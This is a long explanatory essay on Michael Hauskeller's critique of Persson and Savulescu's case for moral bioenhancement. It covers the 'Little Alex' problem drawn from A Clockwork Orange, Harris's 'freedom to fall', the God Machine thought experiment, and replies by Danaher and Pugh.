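# Michael Hauskeller's critique of moral bioenhancement and the "Little Alex" problem

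## What did Persson and Savulescu propose?

Michael Hauskeller is a philosopher who has written since 2007 about the human enhancement project. As he explained it to Jones (2018), in *Researcher in Focus*, this is roughly the idea that people can improve the human condition by using biotechnology to change human nature. He headed a department at the University of Exeter, according to The Philosophical Salon's *About Michael Hauskeller*, and moved to Liverpool in January 2018. Between 2013 and 2017 he argued against moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or brain interventions to improve people's moral motives or conduct. He was writing against the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who think humanity may not survive its own technology without moral bioenhancement. Hauskeller objected that people engineered to be good would lose a freedom worth more than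 the wrongs prevented, and that their engineers would gain a power over them that nobody should have. His example was Alex, the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, whom the state conditions until violence makes him sick.

Persson and Savulescu start from a danger and ask how to reduce it, whereas Hauskeller starts somewhere else. On his University of Liverpool staff page, *Michael Hauskeller*, he says that working out what is permissible does not much interest him. He thinks that people who argue about it are really arguing about who they want to be and what kind of world they want to live in.

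### The case for moral bioenhancement

Persson and Savulescu set out their argument in a 2008 article on the perils of cognitive enhancement (making people cleverer by biomedical means) and then at length in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The argument begins with the claim that harming is easier than benefiting. For example, most people who have a car could drive it into a crowd today and kill several people, but hardly anyone could save several lives today, however much they wanted to. Harming is easier because a living body depends on many things going right, and an attacker has to stop only one of them.

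There are counterexamples. Someone who develops a good vaccine may save millions, but that takes years of work and a lot of cooperation. The asymmetry also matters most at the extreme, because if one person could end all worthwhile life, no good deed by somebody else would make up for it.

Persson and Savulescu use the term "ultimate harm" for making worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. The term is wider than extinction, since people might survive in conditions that left no life worth living. For most of history nobody could cause harm on that scale, but nuclear and biological weapons have changed this. The danger rises with the number of people who have the means. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million people could cause ultimate harm and that each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so over some period. The chance that at least one would is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,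 or about 63 per cent. This is why cognitive enhancement worried them in 2008. If it speeds up science and spreads technical skill, it also increases the number of people who could do something terrible.

Ultimate harm doesn't require a villain, though. As Forsberg and Douglas explain in *Moral enhancement*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Persson and Savulescu also have in mind ordinary moral failings spread over very many people, with climate change as the standard case. Here the argument turns to psychology. In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), Persson and Savulescu describe a mismatch between the power of modern technology and moral capacities that evolution shaped for life in small, close-knit societies. The shortcomings they have in mind are these:

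- People care more about the near future than about the distant future.
- They feel for their family and friends and for those around them, and much less for strangers.
- Their sympathy does not keep pace with numbers. A thousand victims do not move them a thousand times as much as one.
- They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they merely allow.
- When many people cause a harm together, each feels only slightly responsible for it.

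None of this did much damage when people lived in bands of a hundred or so, with stone tools, and could not affect the distant future or strangers on another continent. All five make it harder to respond to climate change, because most of the harm comes late and falls on strangers, in numbers nobody can picture, and each driver's share is too small to feel like causing anything.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need to become morally better and should look for biomedical ways to do so alongside moral education. In *Getting moral enhancement right* (2013), a reply to the bioethicist John Harris, they say that traditional methods such as education are "probably insufficient" to prevent the destruction of life on Earth. People have taught one another morality for thousands of years, but their morals have improved much more slowly than science has advanced.

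This last step is the most open to objection, because the claims about harm, technology and psychology could all be true without there being any drug that helps. And if the problem is collective action, better laws and treaties seem a more obvious remedy than better brains. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Unfit for the Future* that in a democracy people have to vote for those laws, and voters have the same bias towards the near future and the people close to them. That's a fair reason to want better voters, but it doesn't show that medicine can produce them.

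### A cautious proposal?

Persson and Savulescu call their proposal cautious, and their wording supports that description. They ask for research now, and recommend biomedical means of moral enhancement, "should this turn out to be possible", as a supplement to upbringing, teaching and argument.

Persson and Savulescu's caution, however, is much more about whether the treatment will work than about how many people should have it. In the 2008 article they wrote that if anyone developed safe moral enhancements, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, since the people who most needed them would be the least inclined to take them. This helps explain why Hauskeller and others worried about who would be in charge.

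Persson and Savulescu recognised a version of that worry themselves and called it a "bootstrapping" problem. The people who would develop the treatment, give it to others and decide what counts as an improvement are the same morally imperfect people who supposedly need the treatment. If short-sightedness and favouritism are as deep as Persson and Savulescu claim, they will affect the choice of both drug and patients. Moral education has the same difficulty, since parents and teachers are morally imperfect too, and people educate children anyway. But a child can grow up and reject what a teacher told her. Whether someone could reject the effects of a drug in the same way would depend a lot on the drug.

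Forsberg and Douglas report that critics also object that a technology able to make people morally better could presumably make them worse. The proposal therefore depends on flawed people managing these tools well enough to do more good than harm. Persson and Savulescu accept that risk because they think the alternative is so dangerous.

### Better motives or better outcomes

"Moral enhancement" can mean that a person comes to have better motives or to reason better about what to do, or it can mean that her actions have fewer bad consequences, whatever her motives or reasoning. Much of the later dispute depends on which sense a writer is using.

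John Danaher, a legal philosopher at Galway who became one of Hauskeller's main critics, illustrates the difference in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2016), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He imagines an irate driver who gets out of his car in a traffic jam and abuses the driver behind him. If a doctor could intervene in the part of the brain that produces the rage, the man might notice that the other driver is frightened and has done nothing wrong, and stay in his seat for that reason. Or he might feel the same contempt as before but find that he can't act on it. In both cases, he leaves the other driver alone. Danaher calls this "moral conformity", meaning behaviour that fits moral norms, whatever the reason for it.

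The two senses can also diverge in the other direction. A drug that increased empathy would give someone what looks like a better motive, but Forsberg and Douglas point out that it might make her too partial to her own family or group, or hinder her if she were a judge or a neurosurgeon. People also disagree about what a better motive is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, last revised November 2026), Eric Juengst and Daniel Moseley discuss Mark Rowlands's point that the answer depends on one's moral theory. A follower of Kant would want people to get better at testing the principles they act on, a follower of Aristotle would want practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume would want more sympathy.

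Persson and Savulescu mostly want to improve people's motives, above all altruism and a sense of justice, but they want this in order to prevent ultimate harm. This leaves them open to the question of whether something that prevented the catastrophe without changing anyone's character would do just as well. They had raised this possibility themselves in 2012 with the God Machine, an imagined device that changes people's minds whenever they are about to do something gravely wrong. Someone who cares only about outcomes has little reason to object to such a device, although those who care about motives can object that it has not made anyone better.

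### Harris and the freedom to fall

Hauskeller took up an objection that Harris published in 2011. Harris had defended enhancement in a book a few years earlier, and he was happy for people to use biomedical means to improve their thinking, including their moral thinking. Forsberg and Douglas report that he objected to interventions that work directly on emotions or motives and bypass the person's reasoning. A good argument against hitting someone gives the listener a reason she can weigh and accept or reject, while a drug that dampens aggression only makes her less likely to hit.

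Harris feared that such treatments would deny people the option of acting immorally, or at least the chance to govern themselves. He called what they would lose the "freedom to fall", after a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God describes Adam as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Adam had everything he needed to stay good, but he was free to choose otherwise. Harris argued that there is no virtue in doing the right thing when one could not have done anything else.

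Harris also had practical objections that do not depend on any view about freedom. A lone terrorist will not volunteer for moral improvement, so a treatment that other people take will not stop him. Harris also expected the drugs to be too crude for the fine distinctions that good conduct often requires. The same anger, for example, can lead someone to beat a stranger or to step in when somebody else does. Persson and Savulescu replied to the point about terrorists that they were also worried about ordinary failings, so a treatment could lower some of the risk even if only part of the population took it. That reply works for climate change, but unless the treatment is compulsory, it does little about the man with the virus, who was the more frightening half of their original argument.

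Hauskeller reworked the objection about freedom and mostly did not address the practical ones. Harris had said that certain drugs would damage moral agency. Hauskeller asked how much the freedom to do wrong is worth compared with the wrongs people do with it. In the abstract of *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017), he concedes that it is hard to see how a world without moral evil could be worse than one where people freely do evil. He calls the view that it could be "seemingly paradoxical", then defends it. He named this the Little Alex problem. He also shifted part of the objection from free will to power. It troubled him that someone else would have decided what the enhanced person finds good and evil.

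### The exchange and the debate since

Hauskeller's side of the exchange began in 2013 with his book *Better Humans?*, whose third chapter, *Making better humans better*, has as its epigraph the lines in which Alex learns that he is to become "a good boy". The chapter opens with an article in *Time* about how smart drugs might help cancer researchers find a cure faster and give Wall Street executives better judgment. Hauskeller thought the executives were far more likely to find more effective ways of enriching themselves. Persson and Savulescu shared this concern, having started in 2008 from the danger of making people cleverer without making them better, but they and Hauskeller disagree about the remedy.

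Hauskeller also published a five-page article, "The Little Alex Problem", in *The Philosophers' Magazine* in 2013. Persson and Savulescu replied to Hauskeller and another critic, Robert Sparrow, in *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement*, which went online in December 2014 and came out in print in 2015. Their notes cite Hauskeller's book *Better Humans?* and not the magazine article, so they were answering the version in the book. Hauskeller answered them in 2016. His fuller article on Little Alex appeared in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in 2017, with a commentary by the bioethicist Sarah Chan.

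Danaher had read that article before it was published, and in his 2016 post he described it as largely an expanded and updated version of the magazine piece, with very similar arguments. He then turned the post into a paper, published in 2018 in *Moral Enhancement: Critical Perspectives*, which Hauskeller edited with Lewis Coyne.

Philosophers still disagree about moral enhancement. Juengst and Moseley, in their 2026 revision for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credit Persson and Savulescu's work with much of the past decade's interest in the subject, but they also list unresolved objections. Some critics think the plan would require the kind of intrusive social control that morally better people were supposed to make unnecessary. Others ask who would define or measure the improvement. Juengst and Moseley themselves add that a biomedical change might, for example, make someone more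 likely to tell the truth, but lying is sometimes the better thing to do, so any such enhancement may also be a moral disability. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, describe continuing disagreement in the field about what it means to be human and whether anyone may alter it.

Eberl and Ajibola (2025), in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?*, are friendlier to the idea in principle. They think a treatment might help with weakness of will by bringing a person's impulses into line with her own wish to be kinder or calmer. But they also think the practical problems could prove insurmountable if such treatments went on the open market. Researchers would have to develop them ethically, get them to the people who would gain most without tricking or forcing anyone, and make sure the change lasted.

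Some of the discussion has also moved from imaginary treatments to existing drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a research protocol from January 2025, describes a planned review of the ethical arguments for and against using psychedelics for moral enhancement. Savulescu has contributed to this shift as a co-author of *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether technological help would cheapen the achievement of becoming a better person. The paper concludes that it might, but only for certain forms of enhancement, including some of the more speculative and impractical ones.

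## Can freely chosen wrong be better than forced goodness?

### What happens to Alex

Alex, the narrator of Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), is fifteen, leads a small gang and loves classical music. Within two days he and his friends beat up an old schoolmaster, rob a shopkeeper and his wife, and break into a writer's cottage and rape the writer's wife. Alex also rapes two ten-year-old girls and kills an elderly woman by hitting her on the head with a silver statue. A court sends him to prison for fourteen years, but he isn't sorry for any of his crimes. In the prison chapel he reads the Bible for the fighting and the sex, and when the chaplain tells him to meditate on the crucifixion, he imagines himself in a toga, helping to nail Christ to the cross.

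Two years into his sentence, Alex hears of a new treatment and asks the chaplain to put him forward for it. He doesn't know its name or what it involves, only that it gets people out quickly and stops them coming back. The chaplain is wary and tells him, "When a man cannot choose he ceases to be a man," which Alex finds tedious. It would be a stretch to call Alex's request informed consent, given how little he knows about the treatment and that the alternative is up to twelve more years in a prison where six men share a cell for three.

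Martin Amis describes the treatment in his foreword to the 2012 edition of Burgess's novel. Every morning the doctors inject Alex with an emetic, clamp his head, pin his eyes open and make him watch films of beatings, torture and Nazi firing squads. One film's soundtrack is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Alex complains that Beethoven never did anyone any harm, and a doctor replies that it can't be helped and that perhaps this is the punishment element. From then on, both violence and Beethoven make Alex sick.

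As Danaher explains on Philosophical Disquisitions, Alex still has violent urges after the treatment, but nausea follows them so quickly that he no longer acts on them. When the authorities show him off to an audience, he grovels before a man who has provoked him, because nothing else will stop the sickness. The chaplain then protests, in a passage Wiggins quotes in *Like Clockwork*, that Alex has stopped being a wrongdoer but "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice."

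Once Alex is out of prison, he can't fight back when people attack him. Opponents of the government take up his case because he is useful to them. Music drives him to jump from a window. He survives, there is a public outcry, and doctors reverse the conditioning. In an essay that Timely Wisdom (2016) reposted, Burgess wrote that the state went too far when it ruined music for Alex, because this shut him out of "a whole world of non-moral goodness".

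The 1963 American edition ends with Alex listening to Beethoven's Ninth, picturing himself slashing the world's face with a razor, and announcing that he is cured. The British edition has one more chapter, in which Alex, now eighteen, gets bored with violence and starts to want a wife and a baby. In a 1986 introduction, Burgess said that his New York publisher had insisted on the cut. But Carr (2021), in *Did Anthony Burgess hate the American ending of A Clockwork Orange?*, reports that Burgess agreed to the cut in letters to his American editor, and that he had already written "Should we end here?" at the foot of the twentieth chapter in his typescript.

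The choice of ending matters to the philosophy because in the British version Alex ends up free and fairly harmless, so a reader can be glad that the doctors reversed the treatment without thinking that free wrongdoing is better than forced goodness. The American ending is the hard case, because Alex regains his freedom and intends to keep doing wrong.

According to Flavorwire's *Anthony Burgess Explains the Meaning of 'A Clockwork Orange'*, Burgess meant that badness a person freely chooses is better than goodness produced by brainwashing. He went further in the novel's 1986 introduction, writing that evil has to exist along with good so that people can choose between them, and that total goodness is just as "inhuman" as total evil. But to have that choice, people need to be able to do evil; nobody actually has to do it. People in a town where everyone could steal but nobody does have as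 much moral choice as people in a town full of thieves.

### The Little Alex problem

In a passage from the 2013 article that Danaher quotes on Philosophical Disquisitions, Hauskeller separates two thoughts that readers of the novel tend to have together. The first, which he calls "fairly uncontroversial", is that it is wrong to force people to be good. The second is that the goodness itself is "somehow tainted and devaluated by the way it has been produced". The second thought creates the Little Alex problem because it seems to lead to the paradox that the bad is sometimes better than the good.

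One can accept that forcing people is wrong and reject the rest of the argument. Suppose a blackmailer makes a rich man pay for a sick child's operation. The blackmail is wrong, but the operation does the child as much good as if the man had paid out of kindness. Similarly, someone might think the state had no right to treat Alex as it did and still be glad that he has stopped attacking people.

Even if forced goodness is worth less than free goodness, it might still be worth more than free wrongdoing. Hauskeller needs to show that free wrongdoing can be better than forced goodness, because in 2017 he defends the view that a world where people are free and actually do evil can be better than a world with no moral evil.

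The novel is an imperfect test of that claim because so much else is wrong with what the doctors do. They destroy Alex's enjoyment of music, leave him unable to defend himself and make him miserable enough to try to kill himself. If he left prison still loving Beethoven and able to fend off an attacker, but unable to hurt an innocent person, much of the horror would be gone, and only what remained could support Hauskeller.

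### Ranking the possible worlds

Danaher reports that in the 2013 article Hauskeller set out how someone who prizes the freedom to do wrong would have to rank four possible worlds:

| Rank | Are people free to do wrong? | What do they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | They choose to do good |
| Second | Yes | They sometimes choose to do wrong |
| Third | No | They always do good |
| Worst | No | They do wrong |

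Hardly anyone will dispute which worlds rank first and last in this table. The disagreement is about whether the second world is better than the third, and in that comparison "sometimes" covers everything from a few lies and thefts to a century of massacres.

The 2017 article has six worlds because Hauskeller now distinguishes between doing good or bad sometimes and doing it always. This is an improvement because it brings out a case that the shorter list obscures. Someone might well prefer a free world with some thieves to a world of harmless puppets, but not prefer a free world where everyone does wrong all the time. That second preference is a mistake if freedom matters so much that any free world is better than any unfree one, however people behave. If it isn't a mistake, the ranking has to flip at some level of wrongdoing, and the interesting question is what that level is.

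According to Danaher, Hauskeller concedes in the 2017 article that no watertight argument supports putting free wrongdoing above forced goodness, and that the question depends on intuitions and on how one weighs competing values. But much like the prison chaplain speaking to Alex, he appeals to the idea that choosing between good and evil is essential to being human, so that someone who can no longer make that choice has lost much more than one option among many.

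The word "human" may be standing in for "moral agent" here, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and answer for what she does. A newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia is human but can't choose between good and evil. Biologically, Alex is as human after the treatment as before it. Someone without moral choice isn't a moral agent, but that is close to a definition and doesn't explain why a world containing moral agents who do terrible things should be better than a world without them. The ranking can still stand as an intuition, but the word "human" supports it much less than it seemed to.

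*道德生物增強的發條橙困局*, a Chinese article on moral bioenhancement and clockwork oranges, draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf for another reason to dislike a world of people who can't help being good. Wolf argued in 1982 that a perfect moral saint would lead a dull and narrow life. Her saints could choose to do less good in exchange for a fuller life, but people who can't help being good could not. That seems a good reason to leave people free to be less than saintly. But someone who practises the oboe instead of doing another shift at the homeless shelter isn't doing anything evil, so the argument gives no reason to value the freedom to murder.

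### Is freedom good when people misuse it?

Danaher puts Hauskeller's argument into three lines, which come to this:

1. Being free to do wrong, and actually doing it, is morally better overall than being forced to do good.
2. Moral enhancement takes away the freedom to do wrong.
3. So moral enhancement is, in some sense, a morally inferior way of getting people to behave.

He admits the logic is loose. Whether the second line is true depends on what free will is and on how a given treatment works. The first line is a claim about value and would be contentious even if every treatment destroyed freedom.

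Theologians have argued about a very similar question for centuries. If God is all-powerful and perfectly good, it is hard to see why evil exists. A popular answer is that moral freedom is a great good, and that even God could not give it to people and also guarantee they would never misuse it. Danaher points out on Philosophical Disquisitions that this answer requires a ranking like the one Hauskeller describes, with a free and partly wicked world above a well-behaved but unfree one. Burgess, who was raised Catholic, has his chaplain wonder whether God wants goodness or the choice of goodness.

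The comparison shows that others share Hauskeller's view, but it also exposes him to objections that atheists have long made. In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why God couldn't have made people who always freely choose the good. That would be the best world in Hauskeller's table, so if a treatment could bring people closer to it, his ranking would support the treatment. Hauskeller is also in a harder position than the believer in one respect. A believer can say that God may have reasons for allowing evil that no human can see, but someone deciding whether to permit a drug has to rely on reasons that people can give.

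Danaher takes his main objection from the philosophers Derk Pereboom and Steve Maitzen. If freedom were good in itself, a man who savagely murdered ten people would deserve at least slight credit for having done so freely, even if the deaths counted enormously against him. But nobody thinks he deserves any. His freedom seems to have no weight at all, rather than some weight that the murders outweigh.

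In the 2016 post, Danaher conceded that this is only an appeal to intuition and that some people's intuitions may differ. In his 2018 paper, he uses the contrasting case of a millionaire who gives money away. The gift does seem better if the millionaire gives it freely than if somebody makes him, even though the money buys the same things.

In that paper, Danaher concluded from the two cases that moral freedom is probably an "axiological catalyst" rather than an intrinsic good. An intrinsic good makes the world better however people use it. A catalyst has no value alone, but it makes good acts better and bad acts worse. This view is slightly less favorable to freedom than the one in his earlier post, where he gave freedom no weight in the murderer's case. On the catalyst view, a freely chosen murder is worse than one the killer was forced to commit.

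Perhaps freedom only makes the murderer more blameworthy and doesn't make what happened any worse, since the victims are equally dead either way. Likewise, the millionaire would deserve more credit for giving freely, though the gift would do no more good. This objection doesn't help Hauskeller, because if freedom affects only praise and blame, it is even harder to see how it could make up for ten deaths.

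### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people perform 100 acts, each worth +1 if good and −1 if bad, and free acts count double. If nobody is free and all 100 acts are good, the total is 100. If everybody is free and *g* of the acts are good, the total is 2*g* − 2(100 − *g*), or 4*g* − 200. The free world has a higher total than the unfree one only if *g* is more than 75.

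With 90 good acts and ten wrong ones, the free world scores 160 and easily beats the forced one. With 75 good acts the two worlds tie, and with 60 the free world scores 40 and loses badly. On the catalyst view, therefore, Hauskeller's ranking holds when people use their freedom fairly well, but it is false as a general rule.

Giving freedom more weight doesn't fix the rule. If free acts counted ten times as much, the free world would still need more than 55 good acts to score higher than the forced one. If exactly half its acts are bad, it scores zero no matter how large the multiplier is.

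If freedom were instead an intrinsic good, every free act would get the same bonus, whether the act was good or bad. For one free wrong to score higher than one forced good act, the bonus must be more than 2, enough to raise −1 above +1. With a bonus of 3, the free world always scores higher, even if all 100 of its acts are bad. This would give Hauskeller his general rule. But every freely chosen wrong would then score +2, so a murder would make the world better than if nothing had happened, which is very hard to believe in the case of the man who killed ten people.

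### When the stakes are high

The example also treats all wrongs as equally bad. Danaher asks whether a world where a remorseless serial killer freely tortures and rapes children is better than one where something forces him to stop. He thinks this is pretty unlikely. Suppose that 99 of the 100 free acts are good and that the remaining one is worth −100 before doubling. The good acts add 198 and the bad one subtracts 200, for a total of −2. The free world then scores 102 points less than the unfree one, although people in it behave well 99 per cent of the time.

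Persson and Savulescu have something far worse in mind, and they see no value in the freedom to cause ultimate harm. Even someone who sees some value in it would have trouble making it count for much. In the example, the free world with 90 good acts was ahead by 60 points. If a catastrophe would subtract a million points, a 6 in 100,000 chance of one cancels that lead. People who value freedom above everything else also have reason to worry, since ultimate harm would end everyone's freedom.

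This reasoning most directly supports stopping a few terrible acts, which is far from making everyone nicer. Danaher suggests that a defender of moral enhancement could limit it to high-stakes cases, provided that a treatment can be that selective. A selective treatment might work for the lone attacker with a virus, if someone could get him to take it. It suits climate change badly, because a treatment that stopped people contributing to it would affect most of what they do. Danaher adds in a footnote that even unselective enhancement might be justifiable if the stakes are high enough. That would depend on how likely the catastrophe was without the treatment and how much the treatment would reduce that likelihood.

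## Would moral bioenhancement take away the freedom to do wrong?

Persson and Savulescu think the worry about lost freedom comes from misunderstanding what they propose. In their 2015 reply to Hauskeller and Sparrow, they said moral bioenhancement would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice but leave them to deliberate and decide as before. Someone who comes to care more about hungry strangers still has to work out how much to give and to whom, and can still decide to keep her money.

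Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend this view in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* against Harris's charge that such a drug would bypass reasoning. They say that sympathy is always a response to something, such as another person's suffering, so a drug that stopped people thinking about suffering couldn't increase their sympathy. They want people to feel more sympathy when there is a reason for it, which would help someone who is convinced she ought to give to the global poor but keeps spending the money on herself.

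They also argue that women are in general more sympathetic than men but no less free, so a drug that made men more like women in this respect wouldn't make them less free. Men commit roughly nine in ten murders worldwide. If they killed only as often as women do, the number of murders would fall by about 80 per cent. This assumes, very optimistically, that the drug would remove the whole difference. Even then, some men would still kill, as some women do now.

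### Hauskeller's dilemma

Hauskeller (2016) replied in *The Art of Misunderstanding Critics* that moral bioenhancement can't avert ultimate harm, which was the reason for wanting it, unless it determines what people do and so takes away their choice. Otherwise, someone who has had the treatment can still release a virus.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) made a similar complaint about how Persson and Savulescu's wording had changed. In 2008 they wrote about the moral enhancement needed to "ensure" that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, but by 2016 they were writing about "motivation". Harris thinks they retreated a long way without noticing. He has a point about the wording, but a treatment that only made catastrophe less likely could still be worth having. Hauskeller has a further reason to doubt that stronger motives would make it even less likely.

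### Which way do stronger motives push?

Hauskeller argues that stronger moral motives do not determine what a person will aim at. A person who cares more about justice will try harder to bring about whatever she thinks is just, and she may be wrong about that. His example is a terrorist who cares too much about justice. If the terrorist is convinced that his people have suffered a terrible wrong, a stronger sense of justice might only make him more determined to avenge it.

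Persson and Savulescu can answer that he needs more sympathy for his victims and better judgement. They accept that sympathy is often misdirected and say that acting morally takes sound judgement as well as strong feeling, but a drug that strengthens feeling doesn't supply that judgement.

An experiment with an antidepressant shows how hard it can be to say whether a drug has improved someone's morals. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett and colleagues (2010) used citalopram to raise levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 24 healthy volunteers took different drugs on different occasions, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The experiment compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on another messenger,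 norepinephrine.

The volunteers judged dilemmas in which someone could harm others for a good result, such as killing one innocent person to save five. On citalopram, they were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. On citalopram, they rejected fewer unfair offers.

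Rejecting an unfair offer upholds a norm of fairness, but it also costs the other player money. The drug seems to have made people less willing to harm others and, as a result, less willing to punish unfairness. That is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice. Crockett and colleagues also found that the drug had a larger effect on people who were already more empathetic, so it had less effect on those who presumably needed it most.

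*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. This would be good in an armed attacker but bad in a bystander who could stop him. The University of Oxford reports that in a later double-blind trial at University College London, people on citalopram would pay almost twice as much as those on a placebo to prevent harm to themselves or others. Since they also paid more to protect themselves, the drug may have made them dislike harm in general rather than care more about other people.

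A defender of moral bioenhancement can reply that some considerations always count as moral reasons, whatever else a person believes. For example, the fact that an act would cause someone pain always counts against it, so a drug that made people more sensitive to others' pain would push them in a definite direction. This seems right about someone who hurts people for fun, since he has no competing moral cause for the drug to strengthen. But the terrorist has one, because he is thinking about his own people's pain as well as his victims'. If the drug makes him feel both more strongly, what he does may depend on which he thinks about more. Hauskeller's claim is therefore too sweeping, but it holds for some of the people Persson and Savulescu most need to worry about.

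### How much would a partial treatment help?

Suppose, though, that the treatment did push everyone the right way but only made terrible acts less likely. If each of the million people in the earlier illustration has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is about 63 per cent. A treatment that cuts each person's chance by 90 per cent lowers the yearly risk to 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10 per cent. But over ten years the risk is about 63 per cent, the same as in one year without the treatment.

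Hauskeller's dilemma leaves out this kind of treatment. Any of the million people can still choose to cause the catastrophe, but the world is much safer. Without the treatment, a catastrophe within ten years would be almost certain. The treatment makes ten years about as dangerous as one year used to be, and people could use the extra time to develop vaccines or agree on controls. But it does not make anyone safe in the long run. To keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent, it would have to cut each person's chance of causing the catastrophe by 99.99 per cent.

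These figures also assume that everyone takes the treatment. If it worked perfectly but one person in ten refused it, the yearly risk would again be about 10 per cent. The risk would be higher if the most dangerous people refused, as Harris expected terrorists to do.

A treatment could make bad acts 99.99 per cent less likely without removing anyone's choice. Most parents are extremely unlikely to murder their children because they love them, and nobody concludes from this that they lack free will. A treatment's effect on freedom depends on how it makes bad acts unlikely, and the God Machine does so in about the most intrusive way imaginable.

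### The God Machine

The idea behind the God Machine is easier to see in a simpler case that Persson and Savulescu base on a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In this case, a mechanism in your brain would force you to make the right decision if you were about to make a wrong one. You decide rightly on your own, for good reasons, so the mechanism never intervenes. Although you couldn't have decided to do wrong, Persson and Savulescu think you deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because it had no part in what you did.

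The God Machine, a supercomputer, does this for everyone. It monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It does not intervene in lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu accept that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

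They say that neither device is a moral enhancement, since neither improves anyone's motives. A man whom the God Machine stops from killing on Monday may still want to kill on Tuesday. They don't expect anyone to build the God Machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea is justified, and they think it isn't, because the freedom to commit such acts is worth so little compared with what the victims suffer. This is also an answer to the other half of Hauskeller's dilemma, because even if a device did take away people's choice about the worst acts, they would still have a choice in nearly everything else they do.

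Harris repeats his point that people who merely can't do wrong are no better for it. He also argues that people can lose a freedom without ever finding out. If the government secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something even if you never try to travel. Similarly, a dying man might save up painkillers in case he wants to end his life. If the machine replaces them with sugar pills, Harris thinks it has taken away the man's freedom to decide, even if he dies naturally without touching them.

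These examples are convincing, but they all involve things that people are arguably entitled to do. Suppose the police secretly replace a poisoner's cyanide with sugar. Like the dying man, he has lost an option, but hardly anyone would think the police had wronged him. Persson and Savulescu already accept that the God Machine takes away some freedom. They deny only that this freedom is worth much, and that people the machine never had to stop deserve less credit.

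Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, suggests why Harris might still disagree about the credit. On Pugh's reading, Harris thinks people are morally responsible only if their decisions affect what happens in the world. Under the God Machine, there will be no murder whatever a person decides. In *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), Harris wrote that decision-making without the capacity to act is "both morally and practically barren".

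But Pugh points out that one could say it is enough for you to control whether you refrain by yourself or the machine makes you refrain. If you pull a drowning child out of a pool when a lifeguard you haven't noticed is about to jump in, you deserve credit for the rescue even though the child would have survived anyway. The same seems true of someone who resists the temptation to kill when the machine would otherwise have stopped her.

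Harris's worry about trusting the machine is harder to answer. He imagines it deciding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and making all future children blind and incapable of such pleasure. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. However, some acts would stay banned permanently, and if members were about to allow killing the innocent, the machine would change their minds too. The assembly wouldn't really be reviewing those bans, because its members couldn't even decide to lift them. Some constitutions also contain clauses that no parliament may amend, but members can at least argue against those clauses and vote to remove them.

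### Did Alex lose his free will?

Alex's nausea works differently from the God Machine. Pugh notes that Harris uses "freedom to fall" sometimes to mean the freedom to do wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose it. Alex can still decide to hit someone, so he has mainly lost freedom of action. Pugh contrasts this with a "revised Ludovico technique", named after the treatment in the novel, which would take away Alex's freedom of choice by changing his emotions or motives so that he never decided to hit anyone. The prison chaplain's complaint that Alex can no longer choose fits the revised technique better than the one the doctors use.

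The two freedoms affect each other. Someone who can't choose to attack people won't attack them, even if nothing would stop him once he decided to. And as Pugh says, people make choices based on what they think they can do. Once Alex learns that every attempt at violence will make him sick, he may stop considering it.

Whether a treatment takes away freedom of choice also depends on what makes a choice free. Danaher's 2018 paper goes through the main philosophical theories, one of which is that a choice is free only if nothing beforehand has settled it. On that theory, conditioning that makes it certain Alex won't hit anyone leaves him unfree in that respect. A gentler drug might reduce the chance that an angry man hits someone from one in ten to one in a thousand, which would leave his choice unsettled. So on this theory, only treatments that make bad acts impossible take away freedom, and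 Persson and Savulescu would need such treatments if they wanted a guarantee against those acts.

Other philosophers think that a person is free when she can recognise reasons and act on them, even if earlier causes determine what she does. Alex's conditioning makes him less free on this theory too, because he gets sick whether he is attacking an old man or defending himself, although he has a good reason to fight only when defending himself. But Danaher's irate driver might become freer if a drug calmed him enough to see why he should stop. A drug that left him unable to get angry about anything, however, would make him worse at responding to real injustice.

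Another theory, Frankfurt's, considers which desires people want to have. His example is a drug addict who wishes her craving didn't move her to act. When it does, she isn't acting freely. Someone who hates her own temper is in a similar position, and a pill that weakened it could make her freer. Alex, by contrast, enjoys violence and is happy to be someone who enjoys it, so the nausea makes him act against desires he endorses.

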